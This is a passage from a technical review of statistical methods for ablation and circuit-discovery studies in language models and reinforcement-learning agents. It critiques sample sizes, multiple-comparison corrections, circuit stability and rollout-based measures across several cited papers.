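2. Draw as many documents as the test set contains, with replacement, keeping both models' losses for each document together.
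3. Calculate the difference in loss per token, Σ Dᵢ / Σ nᵢ, for the documents drawn.
4. Repeat 2,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

The exponential of this difference is the ratio of the two perplexities. Yu and Zhou used one 256-token passage from each of 2,048 documents and, for the larger of two model sizes, found a difference of −0.0243, with an interval from −0.0255 to −0.0232, which corresponds to a fall in perplexity of 2.3 to 2.5%. The better design still did worse on 18% of the passages, so a test on only a few documents could easily misjudge its advantage. The interval accounts for the choice of documents but not for variation between training runs.

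### Thirty layers labelled from ten sentences

Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, classified all 30 layers of SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, by their effect on perplexity on ten English sentences. The paper gives no confidence intervals. It calls the intervention ablation, but instead of skipping a layer, it replaced the layer's weights with the average of the weights of the two neighbouring layers. The intact model's perplexity was 22.6. These are some of the results:

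| Layer | Change in perplexity | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | +63,419% | Critical, "model brain" |
| 8 | +2,396% | Critical, "core reasoning" |
| 15 | +11.1% | Minor |
| 5 | +8.3% | Redundant |
| 14 | +5.0% | Redundant, "anti-layer" |
| 17 | −0.6% | Redundant, "anti-layer" |
| 0 and 29 | 0.0% | Redundant |

Replacing layer 11 in this way raised perplexity more than 600-fold on the ten test sentences. An unlucky choice of sentences could hardly produce a rise that large, so ten are enough to show that the replacement ruins the model's predictions on ordinary English. But the sentences are factual, definitional and descriptive, and the test doesn't separate reasoning from the rest of language modelling, so the results don't justify calling layer 11 the model's brain or saying that layer 8 reasons.

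The smaller differences are much less reliable. Layer 5 counts as redundant and layer 15 as minor because they fall on either side of a 10% threshold, but their results differ by less than three percentage points. An "anti-layer" is supposed to make the model worse, and the direct evidence that layer 17 is one is a 0.6% fall in perplexity, the lowest of the 28 measured values. If the sentences averaged 15 tokens, the total loss fell by about 0.9 nats over 150 tokens, which a single token would account for if its probability rose from 10% to 25%. Replacing layer 14 made perplexity worse.

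Wietrzykowski's second argument for the anti-layers is that adding random noise to their weights lowered perplexity to 19.4 for layer 14 and 18.5 for layer 17. These improvements are larger, but Wietrzykowski measured them on the same ten sentences and gives one result per layer. Noise in layer 5, which is not on the list of anti-layers, also lowered perplexity, to 21.2.

The change for layers 0 and 29 is exactly zero, probably because each has only one neighbour, which would mean the experiment couldn't test them. In the noise experiment, damaging layer 29 raised perplexity to 1,289, which is hard to reconcile with the label "redundant". The label also depends on what replaces a layer's weights, since setting the weights of two "redundant" layers to zero raised perplexity to about 969,000. Wietrzykowski acknowledges that layers labelled redundant may matter for other tasks and that the anti-layers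 need checking on other models and data.

Resampling the ten sentences would give an interval, but it would probably be too narrow, since bootstraps do badly on samples that small. Testing on more text would be better. In Yu and Zhou's comparison, the difference in loss per token varied between passages with a standard deviation of about 0.027. If the effect of replacing layer 17 varied by the same amount, detecting a 0.6% change with 80% power would take about 160 passages of 256 tokens, each from a different document. If it varied twice as much, which is quite possible for an intervention this crude, it would take about 650. Either number is practical for a model this small. If the interval for the change in loss were then entirely below zero, that would be good evidence that replacing layer 17 with its neighbours' average improves predictions on that kind of text.

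## Picking out important components from many candidates

The sample sizes above apply when the researcher chose the component before seeing any results. Most ablation studies instead score every layer or head and report those with the largest effects. This produces more false findings and exaggerates the effects of the top-ranked components.

### False findings among many tests

Suppose a model has 32 layers, none of which matters for a task, and a researcher tests each one at the 5% level. The expected number of false findings is 32 × 0.05, or 1.6. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

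1 − 0.95³² = 81%

If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had a real effect, testing each at a 5% significance threshold would produce 7.2 false findings on average. Researchers usually test every component on the same questions, so the tests are not independent. This doesn't change the expected number, but false findings then tend to cluster, which usually makes the chance of at least one somewhat lower.

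Holm's method limits the chance of even one false finding to 5%. The researcher sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/32, the next with 0.05/31 and so on, and stops at the first one above its limit. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among those reported. It compares the kth smallest p-value with k × 0.05/32 and accepts everything up to the last one that is within its limit. Here are the five smallest p-values from an invented study of 32 layers:

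| p-value | Limit under Holm | Limit under Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| 0.0012 | 0.0016 | 0.0031 |
| 0.003 | 0.0017 | 0.0047 |
| 0.006 | 0.0017 | 0.0063 |
| 0.02 | 0.0018 | 0.0078 |

Holm selects two layers and Benjamini-Hochberg selects four, if none of the other 27 p-values is within its limit. Benjamini-Hochberg is better for listing candidates, where a few mistakes do little harm, while Holm is better for a claim about one named layer.

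Some experiments use too few random sets for any result to stay significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Kadir and Sonntag drew 20 random sets for each comparison, so the smallest possible p-value was about 0.048. Holm's method requires the smallest of their 12 p-values to be at most 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random sets per comparison.

Correcting for multiple comparisons also can't repair a badly designed test. Kendiukhov applied Benjamini-Hochberg to 95 p-values and 63 stayed significant, so only about three of those should be false positives. But this assumes that each p-value is valid for the claim attached to it, and the one for 20 random heads came from a single random set. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), a study of whether lying and agreeing with mistaken users rely on the same components, corrected 18 tests and found 14 significant. Two of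 the four nonsignificant tests were on a model whose score was already at its ceiling, so they are no evidence that the components don't matter.

### Why the top effect shrinks on new items

These corrections leave the size of the reported effects unchanged, and the largest one is usually too large. Each measured drop is the true drop plus sampling error, and a component is more likely to come first if its error happened to be in its favour. Write Dⱼ for the true drop from ablating component j and D̂ⱼ for the measured one. The largest measured drop is at least as large as any particular D̂ⱼ, so on average

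E[max D̂ⱼ] ≥ max Dⱼ

The component that comes first cannot have a true drop above max Dⱼ, so its measured drop is on average an overestimate.

The measured drop for the top-ranked layer can be much larger than its true effect. Suppose that ablating any one of 32 layers truly lowers accuracy by 5 points, and that a researcher tests each ablation on 100 questions, with 15% of answers changing. The standard error is 3.8 points. The largest of 32 independent errors averages about 2.07 standard errors, so the largest measured drop will average about 13 points. On 100 new questions, the same layer's expected drop is 5 points. If the researcher ranked the layers using 1,000 questions instead, the largest measured drop would average about 7.5 points. The overestimate is also smaller if the layers share much of their error, as they may when tested on the same questions, or if one layer truly matters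 far more than the rest.

### Ranking on some items and confirming on others

The main remedy is to measure the final effects on items that played no part in the ranking:

1. Divide the items before running any ablations, keeping all the questions from one template or passage on the same side.
2. Rank the components on the first part and write down which ones to test and what effect to expect.
3. Measure those components on the second part, with an interval for each effect and matched random controls.
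4. Correct for the number of components tested in step 3. For five layers, Holm's method starts at 0.01 instead of 0.0016.

Huang obtained two nearly identical rankings from such a split, but rankings on tasks more complex than copying may be much less stable.

A researcher can check how stable a ranking is by ranking the components again on each of 1,000 bootstrap samples of the test items. The report can then give the middle 95% of each component's ranks and how often it was in the top five. If the components are ablated one at a time, this needs no further model runs because the scores for each item already exist. A head that ranks first overall but anywhere from 1st to 40th across the resamples is a candidate for more testing, and it would be premature to attribute a function to it.

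### Heads ranked on 80 questions

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, ranked heads and then tested them on separate questions. They studied Laya, a model that chooses between answer options, each with a name and a description. When they moved each name onto another option's description, a fine-tuned version of Laya often still picked the option with the right name, which they call the name shortcut.

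The researchers replaced the output of each of the 448 heads with its mean and measured how much this reduced the lead of the option with the right name on 80 questions. They ranked the heads by this reduction. The ranking questions used two sets of options, company departments and topics. The 160 confirmation questions used two other sets, hardware failures and sentiments, so no question could appear in both groups. The accuracy check is less independent of the ranking, because half of its 320 questions used the same options as the ranking questions.

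| Heads ablated | Shortcut rate, top-ranked heads | Shortcut rate, random heads | Accuracy with correct names, top-ranked heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| 1 | 70.6% | 74.5% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 72.5% | 72.7% | 90.3% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 73.6% | 87.5% |
| 20 | 65.0% | 72.5% | 87.2% |
| 40 | 40.6% | 70.0% | 74.7% |

(The figures for random heads are averages over five sets.)

Ablating the top head lowered the shortcut rate by 8.8 points on the ranking questions and 4.4 points on the new ones. Choosing the head for its large effect on the ranking questions would produce this kind of shrinkage, but the head may also matter less for the new options. The 8.8 points are a net change of seven questions out of 80. Even if no answers had changed in the other direction, McNemar's test would give p = 0.016, while Holm's method for 448 heads requires the smallest p-value to be at most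 0.0001. A head would have to change at least 15 answers in the same direction to meet that threshold. Khan and colleagues rightly describe the effects of single heads as within noise.

The ranking was still somewhat informative, since ablating the top ten heads lowered the shortcut rate by about seven points more than ablating ten random heads. Ablating the top 40 lowered it far more but also damaged accuracy. Khan and colleagues had predicted in writing that ablating the top ten would lower the rate by at least 20 points, but it fell by 8.1. The confirmation questions could have detected a larger effect. Blocking attention from each option's marker to its name in four middle layers cut the rate from 75.0% to 19.4% and left accuracy at 90.0%. The shortcut is therefore real and located in those layers, but no small group of heads accounts for it.

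### Early tests of circuits

Searching for a circuit is the same selection problem with many more candidates. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, or connections between components, and a search may keep only 20 of them.

In 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues tested six previously published circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. In one test, they looked for unnecessary edges by removing each edge and comparing the damage with that from removing an edge on a random path they had added to the circuit. Because this required many tests per circuit, they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of edges tested.

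Two circuits that engineers had built into small models passed all three of the strictest tests. None of the four circuits found in trained models matched the full model's performance closely enough to pass the test of equivalence. Removing about 20% of the edges in the circuit for the task about Mary and John made little difference. The same was true of about half the edges in the circuit for Greater-Than, a task in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. But removing any of the four circuits did significantly more damage than removing random circuits from the rest of the model, so the searches had picked out important components.

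Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that a circuit's score depends heavily on how the experimenter ablates the rest of the model. The original study of the Mary and John circuit reported that the circuit alone recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues varied the replacement value, the positions in the text and whether they ablated whole components or single edges. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. In small transformers compiled from known programs, they found that three search methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly, but only when the definition of "correct" used the same kind of ablation as the search.

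Both papers took the circuit as given. They did not ask whether the same search on different prompts would have found the same one.

### Circuits as statistical estimates

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, which Méloux, Portet and Peyrard presented at the ICML conference in 2026, asks that question. Let S(e, x, x′) be the change in the model's score on input x when edge e takes the value it would have on a contrasting input x′. The edge's importance is the population average

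μ(e) = E[S(e, x, x′)]

A search estimates μ(e) for each edge e from a finite set of prompts, then applies a selection rule, such as keeping the edges with the largest estimates. The resulting circuit is therefore also an estimate, and it can change when the prompts change.

In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues calculated S exactly for every edge and input. An edge's score typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. Exact calculation is too slow for larger models, so researchers usually approximate S with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate every edge's score at once. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

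Méloux and colleagues conclude that finding stable circuits from a finite sample is precarious. If an edge's score has a standard deviation of half its mean, averaging over 100 prompts gives a score accurate to about 5%, but errors of that size can still change which edges make the cut-off. Suppose the last edge inside the circuit has a true score of 1.00 and the first one outside has 0.98. With 100 prompts and independent errors, the search would rank them correctly only about 61% of the time. Ranking them correctly 95% of the time would take about 3,300 prompts.

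To measure the instability, they created 100 bootstrap datasets and ran the whole search on each, using a refined version of EAP called EAP-IG. They compared the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index:

J = edges in both circuits / edges in either circuit

The experiments tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on the task about names, Greater-Than, and subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "is" or "are". They also used fresh datasets from the same prompt generators, as well as paraphrased prompts. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different outputs. The Jaccard index is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges across both, so two circuits of 20 edges that share 14 have an index of 14/26, or 0.54.

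| What changed | Mean Jaccard index | Same, for the five model-task pairs that every row covers | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.43 | 0.440 |
| Fresh datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 | 0.150 |

An index of 0.561 means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. Two random sets of 20 edges would share almost none, so the searches find similar circuits, but individual edges are not reliable.

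Fresh datasets gave more stable circuits than resampling, which is strange because the two should vary about equally if the datasets are the same size and kind. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is robust even though individual edges fluctuate. But the circuits also differed greatly in quality. On the task about names, circuits for Llama-3.2-1B had an error of 0.66 with bootstrap resampling and 0.15 with fresh datasets. A circuit that disagrees with the model on two thirds of inputs describes it poorly, so its instability is weak evidence about the model's real mechanism.

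The search settings mattered even more than the data. For Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama, two circuits found with different settings had an index of only 0.086, yet their errors were similar, at 0.20 and 0.19. In 330 searches for the Greater-Than circuit in GPT-2 small with varied settings, 464 edges appeared at least once, but only seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. Reporting how often each edge appears would be more informative than drawing one circuit.

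Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose that a circuit should have an average index above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets to be called stable. Of the eight model-task pairs in their detailed results, only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement meets this threshold, and its circuit is a single edge under nearly every setting. The threshold also penalizes small circuits. Two seven-edge circuits that share six edges have an index of 6/8, or 0.75. A useful threshold would have to depend on the size of the circuit.

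### Which variation matters

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separate three kinds of variation. First, the circuit changes with a new sample of prompts, which they think a better method can reduce. Second, the circuit changes when the prompts are rephrased, which they think is a serious problem. Third, one fixed circuit matches the model much better on some prompts than on others, which they think is mostly harmless.

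For the first, they offer a new scoring method, CEAP. Both EAP-IG and CEAP move gradually from one prompt to its contrasting partner in K steps. Let aₖ be an edge's activity at step k and gₖ the gradient, which measures how strongly the output depends on that activity. The scores are

EAP-IG = (a_K − a₀) × average of gₖ

CEAP = Σ gₖ (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

Suppose the activity rises by 3 in a first step, when it has no effect on the output (g = 0), and by 1 in a second step, when g = 1. The edge's real contribution is 0 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 1, which is the CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise by the average g, which gives 4 × 0.5 = 2. Wu and colleagues prove that when edges' contributions add up, CEAP always ranks the edges correctly and EAP-IG sometimes does not.

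The CEAP experiments used four sets of 1,000 prompts, drawn without replacement from about 10,000 per task, with each template analysed separately. In four models of the GPT-2 and Pythia families, CEAP's circuits from different sets overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's. According to the abstract, CEAP can substantially reduce how much circuits vary between samples, but the gain differs between settings, and four samples give only six pairwise overlaps, which are not independent. CEAP's circuits did not consistently reproduce the models' behaviour better than EAP-IG's, so although the method makes circuits more repeatable, there is little evidence yet that it makes them more accurate.

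To study rephrasing, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and the circuits overlapped heavily within each group but hardly at all between them. A circuit from one template can also have the opposite effect on another. On "The teachers the parent", the full model gave the correct verb form 0.12 more probability than the wrong one. With a circuit taken from a differently built sentence, it gave the wrong form 0.22 more. This is a single chosen example, but it is a good reason for the confirmation set to include templates that were not used in the ranking.

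Their argument about variation between prompts concerns a finding by Miller and colleagues, who saw faithfulness scores in the tens of thousands of percent on some prompts. They took the wide spread as a sign that the circuit matches the model only on average. Wu and colleagues attribute the extreme values to division by a number close to zero. Unfaithfulness is

U = |circuit's effect − model's effect| / |model's effect|

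where the effect is the change in the preferred answer between the two contrasting prompts. If the circuit misses by 0.05 on two prompts, and the model's effects are 0.50 and 0.01, U is 0.1 on one and 5 on the other. In their data, prompts with very high U usually had tiny model effects, while the absolute gap tended to be larger where the model's effect was larger. The spread remained when they found a separate circuit for each prompt, so averaging over prompts was not the main cause.

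Only some of this variation comes from the division. When the model responds weakly, the most important edges supply a smaller share of the total, so a circuit of fixed size captures less of the behaviour. Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the effects over all prompts before dividing. That avoids the extreme values but lets overshoots on some prompts cancel undershoots on others, which worried Miller and colleagues. Adding up the absolute gaps and dividing by the sum of the model's absolute effects would avoid both problems.

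### Where the two studies disagree

Méloux et al. and Wu et al. agree that a circuit from one dataset is not enough, but they differ on how much better methods can help. Méloux et al. expect any search to be unstable, because the exact scores vary between inputs and every search needs a cut-off. The results with CEAP suggest that some of the instability comes from the approximation, but they don't show how much would remain with exact scores. Even if the variation in faithfulness is harmless, that doesn't settle the question, because Méloux et al. measured variation in the edges' scores instead.

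The results conflict more sharply on rephrasing. Méloux and colleagues found an average index of 0.80 with paraphrased prompts, while Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap between some templates. This may be partly because Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. Méloux and colleagues also did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts, where Wu and colleagues found the clearest split. Overlap between templates is not always near zero; in a small code-writing model, the average index was 0.37 on one task and 0.39 on another.

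Running EAP-IG and CEAP on the same bootstrap datasets, first with templates mixed and then with each template separate, would help resolve both disagreements. If circuits were stable within each template and unstable only in the mixture, the main problem would be that researchers treat several mechanisms as one. If circuits stayed unstable within templates even with thousands of prompts and exact scores, many different circuits would probably describe the model about equally well.

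## Ablating agents trained by reinforcement learning

An ablated language model can be tested on exactly the same questions as the intact one, because its answers don't affect which questions come next. An agent's actions, however, affect its later inputs. If an ablation makes a robot turn left instead of right at the tenth step, everything its camera records afterwards is different, so the intact and ablated agents are no longer being tested on the same inputs.

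Small changes to an agent's actions can therefore have large effects. Suppose an ablation changes 1% of an agent's actions, independently at each step. Over 200 steps, it has an 87% chance of changing at least one action. In Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, one wrong push can make a level unsolvable, so the ablated agent might fail most levels. In a game where the agent can turn back, the same ablation might not affect the outcome.

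Many policies also sample their actions from the probabilities they compute. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, placed the Minecraft agent VPT at an equal distance from two villagers and ran this identical scene about 100 times. The agent went left about as often as right, but in several runs it ignored both villagers, and once it turned around and walked away. A single rollout before an ablation and a single rollout after it could therefore differ this much even if the ablation did nothing.

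A paired comparison that starts both versions from the same levels still helps. Reusing the same random numbers also helps, but mostly until the two versions first choose different actions.

### Three ways to measure the damage

| Measure | How the experimenter gets it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Action probabilities on fixed states | Record a rollout of the intact agent, replay the same observations to the ablated one and compare the probabilities | Whether changes accumulate or the agent recovers, and any state that only the ablated agent reaches |
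| Success in forcing an action | Set a component to the value that should produce a chosen action and count how often the agent takes it | Whether the agent normally uses the component this way, and what it does next |
| Return over rollouts | Let the ablated agent act from start to end and add up the reward | Which decisions changed, and any change in behaviour that costs no reward |

The link between action probabilities and return is exact, but it involves states that a recording of the intact agent may not contain. Let V(s) be the return that the intact agent can expect from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) the return it can expect if it takes action a there and then behaves normally. The effect of the ablation on return is

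J(ablated) − J(intact) = E[Σ (Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ))]

where the states and actions come from rollouts of the ablated agent. (For an agent with memory, the state includes everything it has seen so far.) A large change in probabilities costs nothing where all the actions are about equally good, while a tiny one can be ruinous at a square where one push loses the game.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) show in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that fixed recordings can mislead badly. They ran more than 420,000 rollouts of six robot policies, mostly in simulation. In one experiment on a policy called π0.5, they replaced part of its internal activity with a reconstruction that explained over 95% of the variance but averaged over the 50 positions where the policy plans its movements. The success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The averaging had removed the distinction between approaching an object, handling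 it and finishing the task.

Measures taken during rollouts can also disagree. Grant and colleagues inserted activity recorded on one task into a policy called GR00T N1.5 while it performed another. Its behaviour matched the recorded task 57.0% of the time when they compared the commands it issued, but only 6.7% of the time when they compared the velocity of the robot's hand.

Return is the measure closest to what most people care about, but it is coarse. Jucys and colleagues point out that reward often shows only whether an agent still works.

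### Clearing the memory of a Sokoban network

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) combined rollouts with forced actions to study a recurrent network that plays Sokoban. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer's state has 32 channels, each with one number per square of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and classed 59 as path channels, which represent future moves. For example, a strong value in a "box right" channel means the agent will later push a box right from that square.

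To test whether these channels store a plan, they needed to remove what a channel remembers without removing what it computes from the current board. In simplified form, the network's state is

h(t) = F(x(t), h(t−1))

where x(t) is the current observation. An ordinary ablation would fix a channel's value in h(t). Taufeeque and colleagues instead set its value in h(t−1) to zero and let the network recompute h(t). The channel loses what it carried over from the previous step, but keeps whatever the network can work out again from the board and the other channels. This also keeps its values closer to those the network met in training. A cruder ablation would have been much less informative: when they replaced the whole of h with its mean, the network solved no levels at all.

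They then measured how far the solve rate fell, relative to the intact network, on levels of medium difficulty:

| Channels whose memory they cleared | Number | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% ± 2.8% |
| Random path channels | 37 | 41.3% ± 2.4% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% ± 1.9% |

Comparing 57.6% with 10.5% would be unfair, since the first ablation clears 22 more channels than the second. The random subset of path channels is the same size as the group of 37 other channels, and clearing it still does about four times as much damage. The 41.3% figure may even understate what those path channels store, because the 22 whose memory was not cleared could have restored part of the plan. But Taufeeque and colleagues describe only one random subset, and another might give a rather different result.

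Their forced-action test used 10,000 recorded moves. They edited a group of channels to produce a different move and counted how often the agent made it:

| Channels edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action, copied to every square | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Future box movements | 86.3% |
| Future agent movements | 53.2% |

The next-action channels have the highest scores, yet they are among the 37 channels whose memory hardly matters. The network recomputes its next action at every step, so clearing the old value does little, while overwriting the current value almost completely determines the move. A researcher who relied on forced actions alone would rank these channels above the ones that hold the plan. The agent-movement channels score low partly because the test included moves on which the agent was pushing a box, and those channels matter only when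 it isn't.

All these results come from one trained network. Taufeeque and colleagues also examined four networks trained from other random seeds, which set the initial weights and other chance events in training. In each, an automatic method found 28 to 36 planning channels, compared with 38 identified by hand in the original. They also found similar weights for extending a path from square to square. So the structure recurs, but they did not repeat the memory ablation on the other four networks, and it is unknown whether those would show a drop similar to the original's 57.6%.

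### Steering a second Sokoban agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, using a separately trained agent of the same design. They trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to predict, from the agent's activity at one square, whether the agent would later step onto that square or push a box off it, and in which direction.

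They then used the probes to change the agent's plan. In levels made with a short route and a long one, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a direction that favours the long route at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. This is a much harder test than forcing one action, because the agent has to make a series of consistent moves.

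| Route to change | Vectors used | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's | Trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's | Trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors had about the same length as the trained ones. Their success varied with a standard deviation of up to 38 percentage points across five random probes, so a single random control would have been unreliable here too.

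Bush and colleagues tested 200 levels of each kind, but they made these by reflecting and rotating 25 originals. If all eight versions of a level tend to succeed or fail together, the standard error of the 80.6% is about 8 points instead of 3. That is still much smaller than the gap between 80.6% and 4.1%, but the gap for boxes in layer 1 is less certain.

This experiment shows that the stored moves can direct behaviour over a whole episode, which the drops in solve rate do not establish. Because it adds information instead of removing it, it cannot show how much the agent loses without its plan. Together the two studies are good evidence that these networks store plans and act on them. Both used the same architecture and game, though Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent of another design.

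### A Minecraft agent that rarely succeeds

VPT learned to play Minecraft from videos of people playing, and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded progress towards a diamond pickaxe. It has 64 attention heads, and its attention covers the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. It makes the pickaxe in about 2% of episodes.

That leaves the score very little room to fall, which Huang lists among the conditions to check before drawing a causal claim from an ablation. The chance that the intact agent fails 100 episodes in a row is

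0.98¹⁰⁰ = 13%

so a score of zero in 100 episodes would be poor evidence that an ablation had done any harm. The run of failures would have to reach 149 before its chance in the intact agent fell below 5%.

Earlier milestones are far cheaper to measure. Suppose an ablation halves the agent's success rate from p to q = p/2. For the usual 80% power, each version needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/(p − q)²

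episodes, if the two sets of episodes are independent. Jucys and colleagues put the cost of one rollout at about 15 minutes of processor time:

| Milestone | Intact agent | Ablated agent | Episodes per version | Processor hours for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 2% | 1% | 2,300 | 1,160 |
| Diamond | 20% | 10% | 200 | 100 |
| Iron pickaxe | 80% | 40% | 20 | 10 |

(The formula is only a rough guide for samples as small as 20.) The drawback is that the iron pickaxe can't reveal damage to a skill the agent needs only later.

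Rare behaviour is an even bigger problem for anyone who watches a few rollouts and interprets them. Jucys and colleagues once gave VPT enough logs at the start to make a crafting table. It opened its inventory, picked up the logs, dropped them and went to chop trees. This happened on the first attempt, before they were recording, and didn't happen again for over 500 episodes. If they had ablated a head before that first attempt, they might easily have concluded that the head lets the agent recognize that it already has wood.

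They therefore measured action probabilities on fixed states. They recorded one 300-frame episode, replayed it and, at every frame, zeroed each of the 8,192 outputs of the attention heads in turn. Zeroing a single output meaningfully changed the probability of attacking only when the agent was uncertain. The roughly 2.5 million measurements all come from one episode, so they can't show how this pattern varies between episodes.

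Part of the pattern may be a ceiling effect, because the same fall in log-odds changes a probability of 99.99% far less than one of 40%. Jucys and colleagues found almost the same pattern with log probabilities and concluded that a ceiling effect was not the whole explanation. But log probabilities also change little near 100%, so log-odds would be a better check.

Ablating an attention head can change an agent's action scores without affecting whether it succeeds at a task. According to Jucys and colleagues, an earlier study of VPT by Sonia Joseph and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of each head with its mean. Ablating head 9 in the first attention layer clearly shifted the scores for attacking relative to other actions, but it did not affect whether the agent completed its tasks. One action may have scored too far above the rest for the shift to matter. The agent may also have recovered,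 since it acts 20 times a second and can attack a moment later. The result supports the claim that this head affects the attack score, but not the claim that VPT needs it to chop trees.

Removing a lot at once can cause damage that is obvious without statistics. When Jucys and colleagues reset VPT's memory at every step, the agent struggled to chop a single log and never crafted anything.

### Agents that predict sequences

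A Decision Transformer treats reinforcement learning as sequence prediction. Its input is a series of the form

R(1), s(1), a(1), R(2), s(2), a(2), …

where s is an observation, a is an action and R is the reward-to-go, the total reward still to come. In training, R comes from finished episodes. In use, the experimenter sets R to the result they want, and the model predicts the action that would come next in such an episode. The same position on the board is therefore a different test item for each value of R.

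Joseph Bloom trained a very small one, with a single layer and two attention heads, on a grid where an agent must reach a goal without hitting walls or moving obstacles. In a blog post, Bloom illustrates the effect of replacing each component's output with its mean:

| Component ablated | Reward-to-go | Situation | Probability of moving forward, intact | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | −1 | Facing the goal from above | About 0 | 0.48 |
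| Head 1 | 0.9 | Facing an obstacle | About 0 | 0.90 |
| Feed-forward block | −1 | Facing the goal from the left | About 0 | 0.88 |

(With a reward-to-go of −1, the model should fail, so it normally avoids the goal.)

These changes are large, and Bloom assigns obstacle avoidance to head 1 and goal avoidance to the other two components, depending on the direction of approach. But each row covers only one state, and Bloom calls the analysis a proof of concept rather than rigorous evidence. "Obstacle avoidance" may also be too narrow a label, because the input format codes an obstacle as 6 and the goal as 8, and head 1 discourages moving forward when either is ahead. Bloom had already run 500 simulated episodes at each reward-to-go to check the intact model. Repeating them with each component ablated would show whether the agent hits more obstacles.

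A follow-up post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, describes a three-layer model for a task with only four configurations. The agent sees either a ball or a key, walks down a corridor and must turn towards the matching object, which may be on either side. It's worth testing all four configurations because the model behaves differently in one of them, turning back to look at the first object again. Anyone who tested three chosen at random would have a 25% chance of missing this. Testing all four removes the sampling error from the choice of configuration, but rollouts in this environment can't show how the model would remember anything else. The post patches activity at one decision point and does not yet propose a circuit.

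### Swinging up and balancing a pole

Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, used return to argue that different layers of a policy hold different skills. They trained agents in simulation to swing up a pendulum, to balance a pole on a moving cart, and to swing up a pole on a cart and balance it. Each policy had a first hidden layer of 400 units and a second of 300. They set blocks of neighbouring units to zero and compared the return with the intact agent's.

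| Task | Needs a swing-up | Needs cart control | First layer ablated | Second layer ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up | Yes | No | Return falls steadily | Little effect up to a third of units |
| Cart-pole balance | No | Yes | Little effect up to half of units | Return falls sharply |
| Cart-pole swing-up | Yes | Yes | Return falls steadily | Return falls sharply |

Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first layer represents how to swing up the pole and the second how to control the cart. But the apparent double dissociation in the table comes from separately trained networks, one per row. If chance in training decided which layer of each network was more fragile, the pendulum and balance networks would still differ about half the time. Training several networks for each task would separate the effect of the task from that of the seed. Training one network on all three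 tasks would test more directly whether different layers hold different skills.

The ablated blocks also overlap, so fewer of the ablations are independent than the results suggest. With 30% of the first layer removed, each block has 120 units and starts 10 units after the previous one. That gives 29 blocks, but neighbouring blocks share 110 units, and only three blocks could fit in the layer without overlapping.

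Some ablations raised the return, which Meyes and colleagues attribute to competition between units. They appear to have recorded one episode per ablation, so a lucky starting position could also explain the increases. They acknowledge that the universality of their results is "strongly limited".

### Episodes, levels, environments and training seeds

An agent study can increase its sample at several levels, and each supports a different claim:

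| More of these | What varies between them | What they help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | Random actions and events from one starting state | What the ablation does to this network on this level |
| Levels | Layouts and starting states | What it does to this network on levels of this kind |
| Environments | Games or tasks | Whether the component matters beyond one game |
| Training seeds | Initial weights and experience in training | Whether networks trained this way tend to develop such a component |

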